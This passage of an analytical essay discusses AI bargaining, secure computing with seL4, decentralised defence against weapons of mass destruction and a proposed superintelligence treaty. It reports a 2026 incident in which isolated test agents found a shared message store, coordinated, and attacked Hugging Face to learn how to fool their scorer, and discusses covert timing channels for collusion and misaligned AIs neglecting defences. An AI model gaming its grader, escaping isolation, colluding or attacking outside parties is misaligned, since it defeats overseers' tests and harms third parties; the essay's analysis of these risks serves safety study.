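People therefore do better by attacking while they can. The AI could try to prevent this by promising them a larger share later, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it is stronger. Two AIs might solve this problem by reading each other's code. People can't do that, and this inability could push them into a war as well as shut them out of a coalition.

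Some compromises would change who is stronger in every later dispute, since an AI would become weaker by accepting an off-switch and stronger if people let it improve itself a little. Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities or civilians, but an AI may have neither. His suggestions include giving AIs territory of their own, or a place in democratic institutions, so that both sides have something to lose.

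He restricts the analysis to AIs that are about as powerful as humanity. If one side were vastly stronger, it would lose almost nothing in a war and have no need to bargain. So his model is useful while people could still win a war, but it gives no reason to think they would be safe once superintelligences are far more powerful than humanity.

### What AI agents did in July 2026

An incident in July 2026 gave some evidence of how AIs behave when they unexpectedly find one another. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, each supposedly cut off from the others. A few discovered that they could leave messages in a shared software store. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, and about 700 of these joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

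Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research examined the records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Perhaps a third of the tasks in the test were impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents stuck on these tasks wanted to fool the automatic scorer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. They wrongly thought it would check their work for signs of cheating, and could have passed by submitting answers they had already worked out.

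The agents organised themselves quickly. One of them directed much of the work, and 9 of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled had taken on jobs that traced back to it. Others recruited agents with little time left, pressing them to run experiments that might ruin their own chances but would give the group useful information. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main attack joined in, although they realised that it was unethical and outside their task. They did so partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers. In *Help peer*, Goedecke quotes an agent that noticed its own task would not benefit but still considered helping because the collective might benefit.

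Some of the agents fell into conflicts, and impersonation became enough of a problem that they started signing their messages cryptographically. Wijk and colleagues also describe an agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Goedecke doubts that language models treat each other well by default, and observes that they can write brutal instructions for agents working under them.

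In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra called the incident a major warning shot. The incident is good evidence that keeping agents apart can fail, and that agents can combine without anyone having planned it. These agents did so by exchanging short text messages, without proofs about each other's code. The incident is much weaker evidence about 20 superintelligences with different goals. About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased OpenAI model, and nearly all the rest were copies of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. They had the same goal, and one agent's success took nothing from the others, so they never had to divide the gains. OpenAI had also trained agents to work together in some settings, which may explain part of their behaviour.

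The incident also bears on Yudkowsky's designer and checker, because the investigators had to use AI to examine AI. The agents had left more than 70,000 messages and files, along with transcripts often millions of words long. Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part. It often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators never caught it lying, but they could not rule out that it had. A checker can be too lenient without having made a secret bargain, and people who can't do the checking themselves may be unable to tell whether it has made one.

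## Whether secure computing can keep powerful AIs apart

Miller's case requires that no AI can take over another's computers, though it doesn't require AIs to report honestly on one another. An AI that could break into its rivals' machines would have little reason to trade with them, and it could copy itself onto them until it was no longer small compared with everyone else. In the Foresight Institute chapter on AI, Miller and his co-authors therefore ask for computer security "that is independent of the intelligence of the attacker".

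Secure computing might be able to keep powerful AIs apart, because some defences work against every attacker. A clever burglar can usually get past a lock that stops a stupid one, but a person who knows how to force a draw at noughts and crosses will not lose to a superintelligence, because the method has an answer to every possible move.

Miller and his co-authors think computers can have defences of this kind. Their chapter on computer security, *Uphold Voluntarism: Digital Defense*, points out that a strong enough force can break any physical wall, but a processor can separate two programs' memory almost perfectly with very little overhead. Software also needs better defences than buildings do, because an attack that works on one machine can spread to a billion others with almost no extra effort.

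### Programs that can use only what they receive

Complete separation would be useless, since programs have to work together. But on most computers, a program runs with all the permissions of the person who starts it, so one that only needs to sort a list could delete every file its user owns. Miller and his co-authors compare this to giving a delivery company the keys to your house so that it can collect one parcel, when it would be safer to hand over the parcel.

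In an **object-capability** system, a program can act on something only if it holds a reference to it. The reference both identifies the thing and gives the program the right to use it. A program gets references when it starts, when it creates something new, or when another program passes one on. Miller's language E follows these rules.

Suppose a map program holds a reference to an archive of 1,000 maps, and a delivery program holds one to an account containing 100 credits. The delivery program wants to buy the right to read one map for 5 credits, but neither program trusts the other to pay or deliver second. They could trade like this:

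1. The map program creates a small "reader" that returns that one map and can do nothing else.
2. The delivery program creates a purse and moves 5 credits into it.
3. They give the reader and the purse to an escrow program whose code both have inspected.
4. The escrow program moves the credits into a new purse, so that the delivery program cannot take them back. If the credits are missing, it returns the reader and the trade ends.
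5. It gives the new purse to the map program and the reader to the delivery program.

If the map is useless, the delivery program has wasted 5 credits. If the delivery program passes the reader on to others, the map program has lost control of one map. But the other 95 credits and 999 maps are safe, however clever or dishonest either program is. Both programs still have to rely on the escrow program, the keeper of the accounts and the operating system.

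### What the seL4 proofs establish

The most important part of the operating system here is the kernel, which controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. A mistake in it could let the map program take all 100 credits without holding a reference to them. Heiser (2026) estimates in *seL4* that mainstream operating systems, with tens of millions of lines of code, contain thousands of faults.

Heiser's research group in Sydney created seL4, a kernel of only about 10,000 lines that uses capabilities. It leaves jobs such as storing files and running the network to ordinary programs. In July 2009 its developers completed a proof, which a computer checked, that its code does exactly what its specification describes. Later proofs established that the specification protects three things:

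- **Integrity:** a program cannot change data without permission.
- **Availability:** it cannot interfere with another program's use of resources.
- **Confidentiality:** it cannot learn another program's information without permission.

These proofs cover every possible sequence of requests to the kernel, including ones nobody has thought of. If their assumptions hold, a superintelligence running as an ordinary program would be no better at breaking the verified code than a simple program would be, because there would be no mistake to find.

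According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, nobody has found an error of this kind in the verified code since 2009, although small defects have turned up in every class of unverified code in the kernel. The US defence research agency DARPA invited people at a 2021 hacking conference to take over a drone running seL4, and nobody succeeded. The contest is much weaker evidence than the proof because it tested only the attacks its human participants thought of.

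### What a proof can exclude

A superintelligent attacker would look for mistakes in the proofs' assumptions. The table draws on Heiser's article and the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*.

| Possible source of failure | Could a proof exclude it? | Position for seL4 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes in the kernel's main code | Yes | Excluded in verified versions |
| Mistakes in translating that code for the processor | Yes | Excluded in some versions |
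| Low-level code and the code that starts the kernel | Yes | Mostly an assumption |
| Use of several processor cores at once | Yes | Work in progress |
| Mistakes in programs above the kernel | Yes, given a precise specification | Mostly unproved |
| Secret signals through timing | Only those the hardware model includes | Work in progress |
| Faulty or sabotaged chips | The design, but not the physical chip | An assumption |
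| A specification that omits something important | No | Security proofs reduce the risk |
| Deceived users and physical force | No | Outside the proofs |

One of these assumptions failed in 2026. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) announced a fix for a flaw that let some programs crash the whole system. Every earlier version had the flaw, including verified ones for an older family of Arm chips. It involved the cache, a small, fast memory inside the processor, which the proofs assumed the kernel managed correctly. Developers could extend the proofs to cover such code and have already started on some of it.

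### Hardware that breaks the rules

Rowhammer is a harder problem. Memory chips store data as electric charges, and very heavy use of one row can disturb the charges in neighbouring rows. A program can therefore change data it has no permission to access, using only operations the kernel allows. The proof remains valid, but it assumes that data changes only when a program writes to it. In such cases, Heiser writes, "all bets are off". Engineers can make chips that resist the effect, but they have to test this on real chips because no proof about software can establish it.

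Somebody could also sabotage a chip. Miller and his co-authors think it likely that US intelligence has already ordered chipmakers to install backdoors, though they give no direct evidence. A public blockchain offers some protection because many machines repeat the same computation and compare results, but Miller and his co-authors acknowledge that this is vastly more expensive than running the computation once. This protection would also fail if most of the machines contained the same sabotaged chip, which is a serious worry while TSMC dominates advanced chipmaking.

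Timing matters particularly if AIs want to collude. A program's memory use slightly changes how quickly other programs run, so two programs with no permission to communicate could use these changes as a code. *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* (Sison, 2026) describes work on "time protection", which aims to close such channels. According to a post on Heiser's blog, current processors cannot clear all the traces a program leaves behind. Researchers at ETH Zurich added an instruction for this to an open-source processor and found that it was easy to do and added little overhead, so the obstacle here is persuading chipmakers to adopt it.

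### Specifications that leave something out

A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but the specification may not capture what people wanted. *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification*, another post on Heiser's blog, illustrates this with a program that sorts lists of numbers. If the specification requires only that the output be in increasing order and the same length as the input, a program that turns 40, 10, 30 into 0, 1, 2 would pass. Requiring every number in the output to come from the input is still not enough, because the program could turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1.

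Even a specification for sorting is easy to get wrong, and one for a society of AIs would be much harder to get right. Programmers can state precisely that nobody may spend credits without a reference to the purse, but nobody knows how to state "this person agreed freely" or "this AI does no harm" as precisely. Security can therefore enforce Miller's rules about who controls what, but people still have to decide whether those rules are fair.

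### Other programs, users and physical force

A verified kernel also enforces whatever permissions its users set up, including bad ones. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, warns that downloading seL4 does not give users a verified system, because much depends on how they design and start the rest of it. Flaws can also survive in the unproved parts of verified programs. *Who watches the watchers* describes a flaw in a file-compression library with machine-checked proofs. The proofs did not cover the code that opens archive files, which contained the flaw.

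Miller and his co-authors suggest running old programs inside sealed compartments, since they do not expect anyone to rewrite all the world's software. An attacker who takes over one program then cannot reach the rest. This limits the damage but does not protect the program inside each compartment. If that program runs a power station, the attacker could still shut the station down.

Capabilities also would not stop AIs from choosing to combine. If the designers of a system on seL4 let every agent write to a shared store, like the one the Hugging Face attackers used, the kernel would let them exchange messages through it. Collusion is voluntary for the AIs involved, so a system built to prevent only involuntary interactions will not prevent it. Designers can refuse to connect AIs to each other, but that also prevents the AIs from trading.

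People are another weak point. Miller and his co-authors concede that a trickster can talk someone into giving away a capability as easily as a password. Least privilege limits the loss to the rights that person holds, but somebody has to hold the most powerful ones. On seL4, the first program to start receives control of all free memory and can later take back whatever it shares. A rival therefore has power over any AI that rents space on its machine, even if the kernel is perfect.

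Someone could also steal the computer, cut off its power or threaten its operators, and no proof can prevent that. The Foresight Institute chapter accepts that computer security is the main concern only as long as AIs cannot act physically. Once AIs control robots or weapons, the chapter calls for positioning those machines to keep one another in check.

### AI that finds flaws

Ordinary software became much less safe in 2026. Anthropic reported in April that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw it found had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic expects defenders to benefit more in the long run, though attackers may benefit more at first.

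Finding flaws has become much quicker than fixing them. Mythos found 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Outside firms checked 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or about 91%. By 22 May, maintainers had received 1,596 reports but had put only 97 fixes in place. In 2022 Heiser predicted on his blog that machine learning would help attackers more than defenders, because people would still have to repair the flaws and then test and install the fixes. AI may now speed up the repairs too, but somebody still has to install them on machines that may be decades old.

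The best software is probably less fragile than the totals suggest. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by the maintainer of curl, a very widely used data-transfer tool, reports just one flaw. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* notes that such models do best on well-known open-source code, so the results may not carry over to specialised industrial software.

AI has also examined seL4. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic for reporting several of the problems that version 17.0.0 fixed, all of them in code that the proofs do not cover. This is what Miller's argument predicts, and it suggests that a stronger AI would also concentrate on unproven code.

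### AI that writes proofs

Little software has a proof, mainly because proofs take so much work. The original seL4 proof took 11 person-years and about 165,000 lines to cover 8,500 lines of code. The effort also grows roughly with the square of the specification's length. Kleppmann (2025) guesses in *Prediction* that only a few hundred people in the world can write such proofs, but expects AI to reduce the work enough to make them practical for ordinary software.

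Proofs suit AI unusually well because a small, trusted program can check them. If an AI makes a mistake or tries to cheat, the checker rejects the proof, so people can safely use proofs from an AI they do not trust. AI systems can already prove most of the theorems in a test set taken from seL4, though people had already written the statements to be proved.

People would still have to check that each theorem matches what they want to guarantee. The specification of seL4 is about 4,900 lines long, far shorter than the 165,000 lines of proof but more than half the length of the code. An AI that wrote both the specification and the proof could leave a gap in the specification, and the proof would still pass the checker.

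People who work with seL4 are fairly optimistic. Martin Dehnel-Wild of Kry10, a company that builds on the kernel, writes in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) that AI is "rapidly lowering the barrier to entry". Heiser expects his group to finish verifying LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, in 2027. Most of its parts have fewer than 500 lines of code, and splitting a system into small parts can greatly reduce the work of proving it correct.

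Dehnel-Wild also says security aims to make attacks so costly that adversaries go elsewhere. This is sensible for a company facing human criminals, but it falls well short of what Miller needs. A superintelligence with millions of copies could attack everyone at once and use the weakly defended machines it captured as extra computing power against the rest.

Adoption is therefore as important as proof. Capability systems have existed for about sixty years, according to the survey *SoK* (2026), but mainstream computers still do not rely on them. Miller and his co-authors say this is partly because the world has not been hostile enough, so companies could survive with insecure software and patch it after each attack. Tools like Mythos may change that. New European standards for operating systems are also due to accept formal proof as a way to meet security requirements.

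If verified systems spread before anyone builds a superintelligence, they would give other AIs and people a head start on defence. But seL4 has so far been used mainly in drones, cars and other specialised equipment. The most powerful AIs run in data centres, on thousands of processors at once. These are the machines an AI would most want to seize, yet an abstract from the 2026 summit describes seL4's use in large server systems as "underexplored".

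## Defence against cheap weapons of mass destruction without a central enforcer

Even perfectly secure computers would not stop someone from spreading a deadly disease. So far, only states and armies have deliberately killed millions of people. If technology let a few people do it cheaply, somebody would have to be able to stop them wherever they were. Independent countries cannot guarantee that, because an attacker needs only one place that nobody is monitoring. This problem is the strongest reason to want a central power.

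### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. His main example is a nuclear bomb that is easy to make. Real nuclear bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Suppose a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. No government could have kept the secret for long or confiscated all the glass, and some people would have used the discovery to destroy cities.

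Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing serious crimes, and no world body can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary so much that a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means the death of at least 15% of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

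Some people would use weapons of mass destruction if they could. Members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, tried and failed to make biological weapons in the 1990s, and in 1995 they killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use an easily made weapon of mass destruction, undeterred by any threat. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If each could destroy one city and the police stopped 99.9% of them, the world would lose eight cities, and civilisation would probably survive. If any one of them could kill billions, the police would have to stop all 8,000. To have even a 90% chance of doing that, their chance of missing each attacker could be no higher than about one in 76,000.

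Bostrom considers gentler solutions and thinks they are too weak. Ending all technological development would be a catastrophe in itself. Reducing the number of people who want to destroy civilisation would help less than one might expect. If it would take between 1 and 100,000 attackers to devastate civilisation, with each tenfold range equally likely, then 8,000 willing attackers would create about a 78% chance of devastation. Halving their number would lower it only to 72%.

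The remaining option is extremely effective policing. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" around their neck, fitted with cameras and microphones. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive, and an officer who sees something suspicious can send the police or a drone. He estimates that monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world output if the cost fell to about $140 per person a year.

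The world would also need strong global governance, because a country that refused to watch its citizens, perhaps out of respect for their privacy, would leave everyone else exposed. Bostrom notes that, for the purposes of this argument, a single dominant superpower could provide that governance. He would want the surveillance system in place early, since a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react. People could build it and leave most of it switched off, though he accepts that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism".

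He claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. He also leaves open whether the protection would be worth the dangers of surveillance and world government. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

The physicist Michael Nielsen is more worried. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he expects that under existing institutions people will probably discover "recipes for ruin", simple instructions for doing catastrophic damage cheaply, and that superintelligence would make this happen sooner. Whether something is such a recipe depends partly on what defences exist when it is discovered. A germ that devastates one population may do little harm to an immune one. Nielsen's worst case is a "dominant" recipe, against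 which no defence works. Self-replicating machines that are easy to make might be one, and the only protection would then be to prevent the research that leads to them.

### A shield with many owners

Miller and his co-authors accept much of this diagnosis and call the danger "small kills all". They reject a central enforcer, chiefly because it would be a single point of failure. In the Foresight Institute chapter on physical threats, they propose that many parties jointly run an active shield:

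1. Each party owns sensors that record dangerous kinds of activity, such as work with equipment that makes DNA. The sensors encrypt what they record.
2. Software examines the encrypted records. It reveals something only when a record matches a trigger that the parties have agreed in advance.
3. When that happens, robots or other machines intervene to stop the attack.
4. The parts of the shield also watch one another and combine against any part that misuses force.

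The first step is much harder for biology than for nuclear weapons. Uranium plants are large, and nobody has an innocent private reason to do anything resembling a nuclear test. But a vaccine laboratory may look much like a weapons laboratory, and either might fit in a small building. Miller and his co-authors admit that the sensors might have to reach into people's homes.

The second step is meant to make this bearable. The researcher Ben Garfinkel points out that a bomb-sniffing dog reacts to explosives without revealing what else is in the bag. Computers can do something similar with homomorphic encryption, which lets them process data without decrypting it. Some face-recognition systems already use it to report only whether a picture shows a suspect. An operator might also use a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, to prove that the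 software applied only the agreed triggers.

The writer David Brin has suggested letting everybody see all the recordings, as a simpler check on those who do the watching. Miller and his co-authors object that this would destroy privacy and that parties with the resources to analyse the recordings far better than others would gain a growing advantage.

### Leaks, false evidence and collusion

The other parts of the shield can detect when one part attacks someone, but not when it secretly copies private data. Miller and his co-authors think this makes mutual monitoring the hardest part of the design, since a system that hides what it observes cannot easily prove that it isn't leaking it. Encryption helps, because an operator who holds only encrypted records has little to leak. However, a sensor captures the scene before encrypting it, so a sabotaged chip could send out an unencrypted copy.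 Anyone who gathered enough secrets this way could blackmail the people who run the rest of the shield, which would destroy the balance of power among its owners without any visible attack.

Sensor data can also be false. Cryptography can prove that a program handled a record correctly, but not that the record matches the world, which blockchain developers call the oracle problem. Someone secretly building a weapon might show a sensor an old recording or move the work out of its view. Overlapping sensors from rival makers would make such deception harder, though a capable AI might deceive several at once.

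Making the whole design public, as planned, would let everyone check that the shield contains no hidden powers, but it would also let a plotter study the triggers and look for a way around them. Unlike a good encryption method, a rule for spotting suspicious behaviour usually does not stay secure when everybody knows how it works.

The shield's owners could make the triggers more sensitive in response, but that would cause more false alarms. Suppose the shield watches 8 billion people, 8,000 of whom are plotting an attack. If it catches 99% of the plotters and wrongly flags one innocent person in 10,000, it will flag about 7,900 plotters and 800,000 innocent people, or roughly a hundred innocent people per plotter. Bostrom thinks the public might accept jailing people at that ratio after an easy nuclear weapon had destroyed a few great cities. Jailing them before any such attack would be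 much harder to justify, and the shield would still miss 80 plotters.

The last step fails if the strongest owners work together. Suppose ten countries run the shield, with two owning 30% of its machines each and the other eight owning 5% each. If any one country acts alone, even one of the two largest, the other nine can overpower it. But if the two largest act together, they have 60% of the machines, and the other eight cannot stop them. Military power today is distributed at least as unevenly. Miller and his co-authors acknowledge that the United States and China would have to give up considerable military power before the world could have a balanced shield.

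### Who would switch it on first

They also acknowledge that introducing the shield would be dangerous. All parties would gain from deploying it together, but if one seemed about to deploy it alone, the others might attack first to avoid living under it. "We have no simple answer to this problem," they write.

A state able to build a shield that respects privacy could also build one that does not. The US National Security Agency has already faced such a choice. William Binney, a senior official there, developed a prototype called ThinThread, which kept data about individuals encrypted unless a judge found good reason to connect them with a serious crime. The agency cancelled it and eventually adopted a system without those protections.

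Miller and his co-authors fear a permanent military takeover, but they would still try to build a shield because they expect automated surveillance and enforcement to arrive anyway, with even weaker controls. This argument is reasonable if a careful project would replace a careless one. But a public effort to perfect tiny sensors and robot police could instead make careless projects more likely, because it would give every government most of the parts for a shield of its own.

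As a more modest first step, they want every machine that can kill people to carry a recorder, with the footage made public after a delay. They would accept a delay of twenty years at first, then negotiate for a shorter one. They also favour mutual defence pacts and voluntary restraint, such as scientists' pause on some genetic engineering experiments in the 1970s. If 99% of people keep to such rules, they suggest, the rest of civilisation can deal with the other 1%. That is true of many dangers, but not if one person in that 1% has a weapon that could kill billions.

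### Making attacks fail

A world without a ruler might also stay safe if attacking weren't worthwhile. PulseAugur's *AI security discourse explores attacker's dilemma vs. defender's advantage* summarises a 2026 LessWrong post in which Naci Cankaya makes this case. Security experts often speak of a defender's dilemma, in which attacking is the better strategy. Cankaya wants to create an attacker's dilemma by making attackers more likely to be caught, punished, or stopped before they benefit.

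Suppose a successful attack is worth 100 to the attacker, and an attacker who gets caught gains nothing and loses 50. The attack is worth trying unless the chance of getting caught is above two-thirds. If an attacker who gets caught loses 400 instead, a chance of just over one-fifth is enough to deter the attack. The threat of severe punishment could restrain states and companies, which have a lot to lose. It would not restrain someone who is willing to die, or an AI that expects to win so completely that nobody could punish it. Only stopping the attack in time would work against them.

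Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin focuses on making attacks fail. In *d/acc* (2025), he argues for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, as long as they do not give central authorities more power. (The name stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration.) He thinks free societies do best where defence is easy, as in mountainous Switzerland. Where attack is easy, he expects either a catastrophe or a self-appointed protector who never leaves. He would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down all the wolves (quoted in Kokotajlo, 2025, *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*).

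Buterin illustrates this with an imaginary pandemic in 2042. Wastewater monitoring has already helped stop two outbreaks, most buildings filter their air, and pocket testers can detect the new virus within a day or so of its identification. About 60% of people wear masks when their tester finds the virus nearby and stay at home if they are infected. The disease dies out within two months.

As an invented example, suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and filters cut this by 40%, to 1.8. If 60% of people also take precautions that make them 80% less likely to pass the disease on, each infected person infects about 0.94 others on average. An outbreak that starts with 100 cases then ends after about 1,600 cases in total. Without any of these measures, the tenth round of infection alone would add nearly six million cases.

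This kind of defence has a great advantage over policing because it works even though 40% of people ignore the advice, whereas a police force may fail if it misses one attacker in 76,000. It also does not require anyone to identify the attacker or search homes. But if each case would normally infect six people, the same measures would leave an average of 1.9, and the epidemic would keep growing until people did more. Filters would also not help against one of Nielsen's dominant recipes.

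The objection Buterin finds most compelling is that superintelligence could arrive within about six years, before these defences are ready. He would make people legally liable for harm their AI causes, and perhaps also the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. That would give hospitals, laboratories and data centres a strong reason to secure their systems. If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all approved their use every week. Buterin regards both measures as temporary. The second would create a limited central enforcer, since the three bodies could halt advanced AI everywhere but could not search homes or command armies.

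### AI and the balance between attack and defence in biology

This strategy's prospects depend on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. One worry is that it could give beginners the knowledge of trained biologists. "Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology" (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether 153 novices completed a core set of tasks in a real laboratory. Hands-on skill seems to have been a barrier, but the models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones are far more capable.

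Anthropic applies stricter safeguards to models that might help someone make biological weapons. But a developer has to test a model to judge whether it needs these safeguards, and tests of one model may not predict a sudden jump in ability in the next.

Defenders have different bottlenecks from attackers. Scientists designed a Covid-19 vaccine within days of learning the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, yet mass vaccination began only in December, after trials and manufacturing. AI can speed up design much more easily than trials or factory construction. This favours defences that work against many diseases and that people can install beforehand, such as air filters. Bostrom also suggests leaving DNA synthesis to a small number of closely monitored providers. This would need far less surveillance than making everyone wear a freedom tag, but every country would have to take part,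 since an attacker could go to any provider that did not check its customers.

The attacker might also be an AI. In one ending of AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, AIs wipe out humanity with biological weapons. Buterin replied in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the same scenario has medicine curing cancer and even ageing by 2029, and that a world with such powers should be able to defend itself far better than today's. Kokotajlo agreed that good preparation could defeat any particular weapon, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one he had described. But he asked who would build the defences if the most capable AIs were all misaligned. Those AIs could fund many protective projects for show while neglecting the few that would stop them.

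Tom Davidson, one of the researchers behind the report on AI-enabled coups, suggested a test in the same discussion. A company could ask its AI for the fifty most promising defences and have human experts draw up their own list. If the AI missed an excellent idea that the experts found, that would be grounds for suspicion. Kokotajlo doubted that people would agree on what the omission meant, because an AI with bad intentions and one with slightly different priorities could produce the same list. Yudkowsky, in another comment there, doubted that people build defences in advance even when they can. He asked why nobody had already made an AI that could talk people out of delusions that other AIs had encouraged.

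Kokotajlo and Davidson also disagreed about how much a lead would matter. Kokotajlo feared that a friendly AI six months behind a hostile one would lose, since the hostile AI might think of an attack the other had not foreseen, or sabotage its preparations. Davidson thought six months would matter little if it took years to install new equipment across the world and an AI takeover was also years away. If the takeover came sooner, people would have to rely mainly on what they had already installed.

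## Whether a ban on superintelligence makes a singleton more likely

Agreeing not to build superintelligence yet could give people more time to develop defences and research alignment. Yudkowsky wants a worldwide treaty for this purpose. According to the summary on the Lifeboat Foundation page, Miller thinks a pause would make a singleton more likely. The summary gives no reasons, so judging the claim requires working out how a pause could have that effect.

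### What the treaty would ban, check and enforce

MIRI's researchers set out a full draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. It limits the amount of arithmetic that goes into training an AI:

| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10²² | No oversight |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only approved methods |
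| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with a few exceptions such as some medical AI |

Training some open-weight models of 2025 had already used several times more compute than the upper limit. Under the ban, people could keep using existing models but could not train them much further.

Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, AI chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

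Limits on chips would not be enough for long, because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of AI ability to about a third each year. After four years at that rate, 16 chips could do in nine days what once took them two years. The treaty would therefore also ban research into more efficient training and better AI chips.

The United States and China would lead an executive council, and each could veto its decisions. A technical body would run inspections, and countries would have to open a suspected site within 24 hours of the council calling for one. A member could leave with a year's notice but would have to give up its large sets of AI chips. If diplomacy and sanctions failed, members could sabotage or bomb a project anywhere, including in a country that had never signed. They could not use such an attack as an excuse to take territory, and other members would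 agree not to retaliate.

MIRI's researchers argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify the treaty. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up, so the treaty would have to cover every country. The pause would end once alignment research had a long record of success, perhaps after decades.

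The draft concentrates on training because it was not clear in August 2025 that running the AIs of the time could bring superintelligence much closer. That assumption is already weakening, because AIs now do a growing share of the leading companies' research. Inspectors would therefore also have to monitor how people use existing models, which MIRI's researchers expected to be more invasive and possibly unworkable.

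### How a ban could lead to a singleton

Three routes seem plausible. All are reconstructions, though the second resembles an objection that Miller and his co-authors make to any central enforcer.

A project that secretly broke a ban would have no rivals close behind it. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, rivals only three weeks behind could survive an attack that took a month. If they had obeyed the ban and needed a year to catch up, an attack that took almost a year could still succeed.

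However, the project would first have to get from today's AI to superintelligence without anyone noticing. It would probably need thousands of chips and could not draw on openly published research. Any of its staff could also reveal it, and the treaty would offer whistleblowers asylum.

The enforcers might also become too powerful. The draft would let the council disable chips remotely if it could not verify how their owners were using them. But the technical body would have no army and would rely heavily on national intelligence agencies. The American and Chinese vetoes would also stop either country from turning the council against the other.

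Smaller countries would have less protection. The council could amend the treaty without their consent, and a country that left would still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. The treaty would give two powers joint control of one technology, which is less than a singleton but far from the dispersed power Miller wants.

MIRI's researchers reply that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence if there is no treaty. Two of them had been less definite earlier that year in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), which rated several futures for the risk of locking in something bad, such as a permanent global dictatorship. It rated the risk as high under an American project to dominate AI, but medium under both a halt and a lightly regulated future much like the present.

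Finally, a ban might leave fewer contenders if it collapsed. Many AI companies would have closed or turned to other work, and most chips would be in a limited number of known buildings. A government could seize the chips on its territory and start well ahead of countries with few. The draft treats this concentration as a safeguard, since other countries would know what to disable. It also mentions stronger precautions, such as letting the United States and China each install switches that could permanently shut down the other's chips. If these worked, a country that broke the treaty would soon lose its advantage.

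### How often the ban would have to fail

A superintelligence built in defiance of a ban would plausibly be more likely to become a singleton than one built in an open race. But a ban also reduces the chance that anyone builds one. Whether a ban raises the overall chance of a singleton therefore depends on how likely the ban is to fail.

Suppose an open race would certainly produce superintelligence and would have a 30% chance of ending in a singleton. Suppose also that if someone broke a ban and built superintelligence, the chance of a singleton would be 90%. The ban would then make a singleton more likely only if its chance of failing were more than one in three. With a 2% chance of failure each year, the cumulative chance would reach one in three after about 20 years.

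Now suppose the open race had an 80% chance of ending in a singleton. The ban would have to fail more than about 89% of the time to make a singleton more likely. Miller's objection is therefore strongest if he is right that open competition would probably keep power divided. Someone who expects the first superintelligence to overpower everyone could share his fear of a singleton and support the treaty because of it.

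The calculation leaves out what happens if the ban ends as planned. The MIRI researchers suggest that one condition for lifting it might be a globally monitored AI project. Miller could fairly object that a single official project, with every competitor still banned, might be the most direct route to a singleton. The treaty's supporters would need to explain either how several independent groups could resume work safely or why the project's owners would not become the world's rulers.

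### Attacking out of fear

In the Foresight Institute chapter on AI, Miller and his co-authors don't discuss a pause, but they warn of first-strike instability, in which fear of a rival's coming dominance gives each side a reason to attack first. Several countries have nuclear weapons. If one of them believed that a rival's AI would soon let it conquer the world, it might see an immediate attack as its last chance to stay independent. They point out that this holds even if such an AI is impossible, as long as people believe in it.

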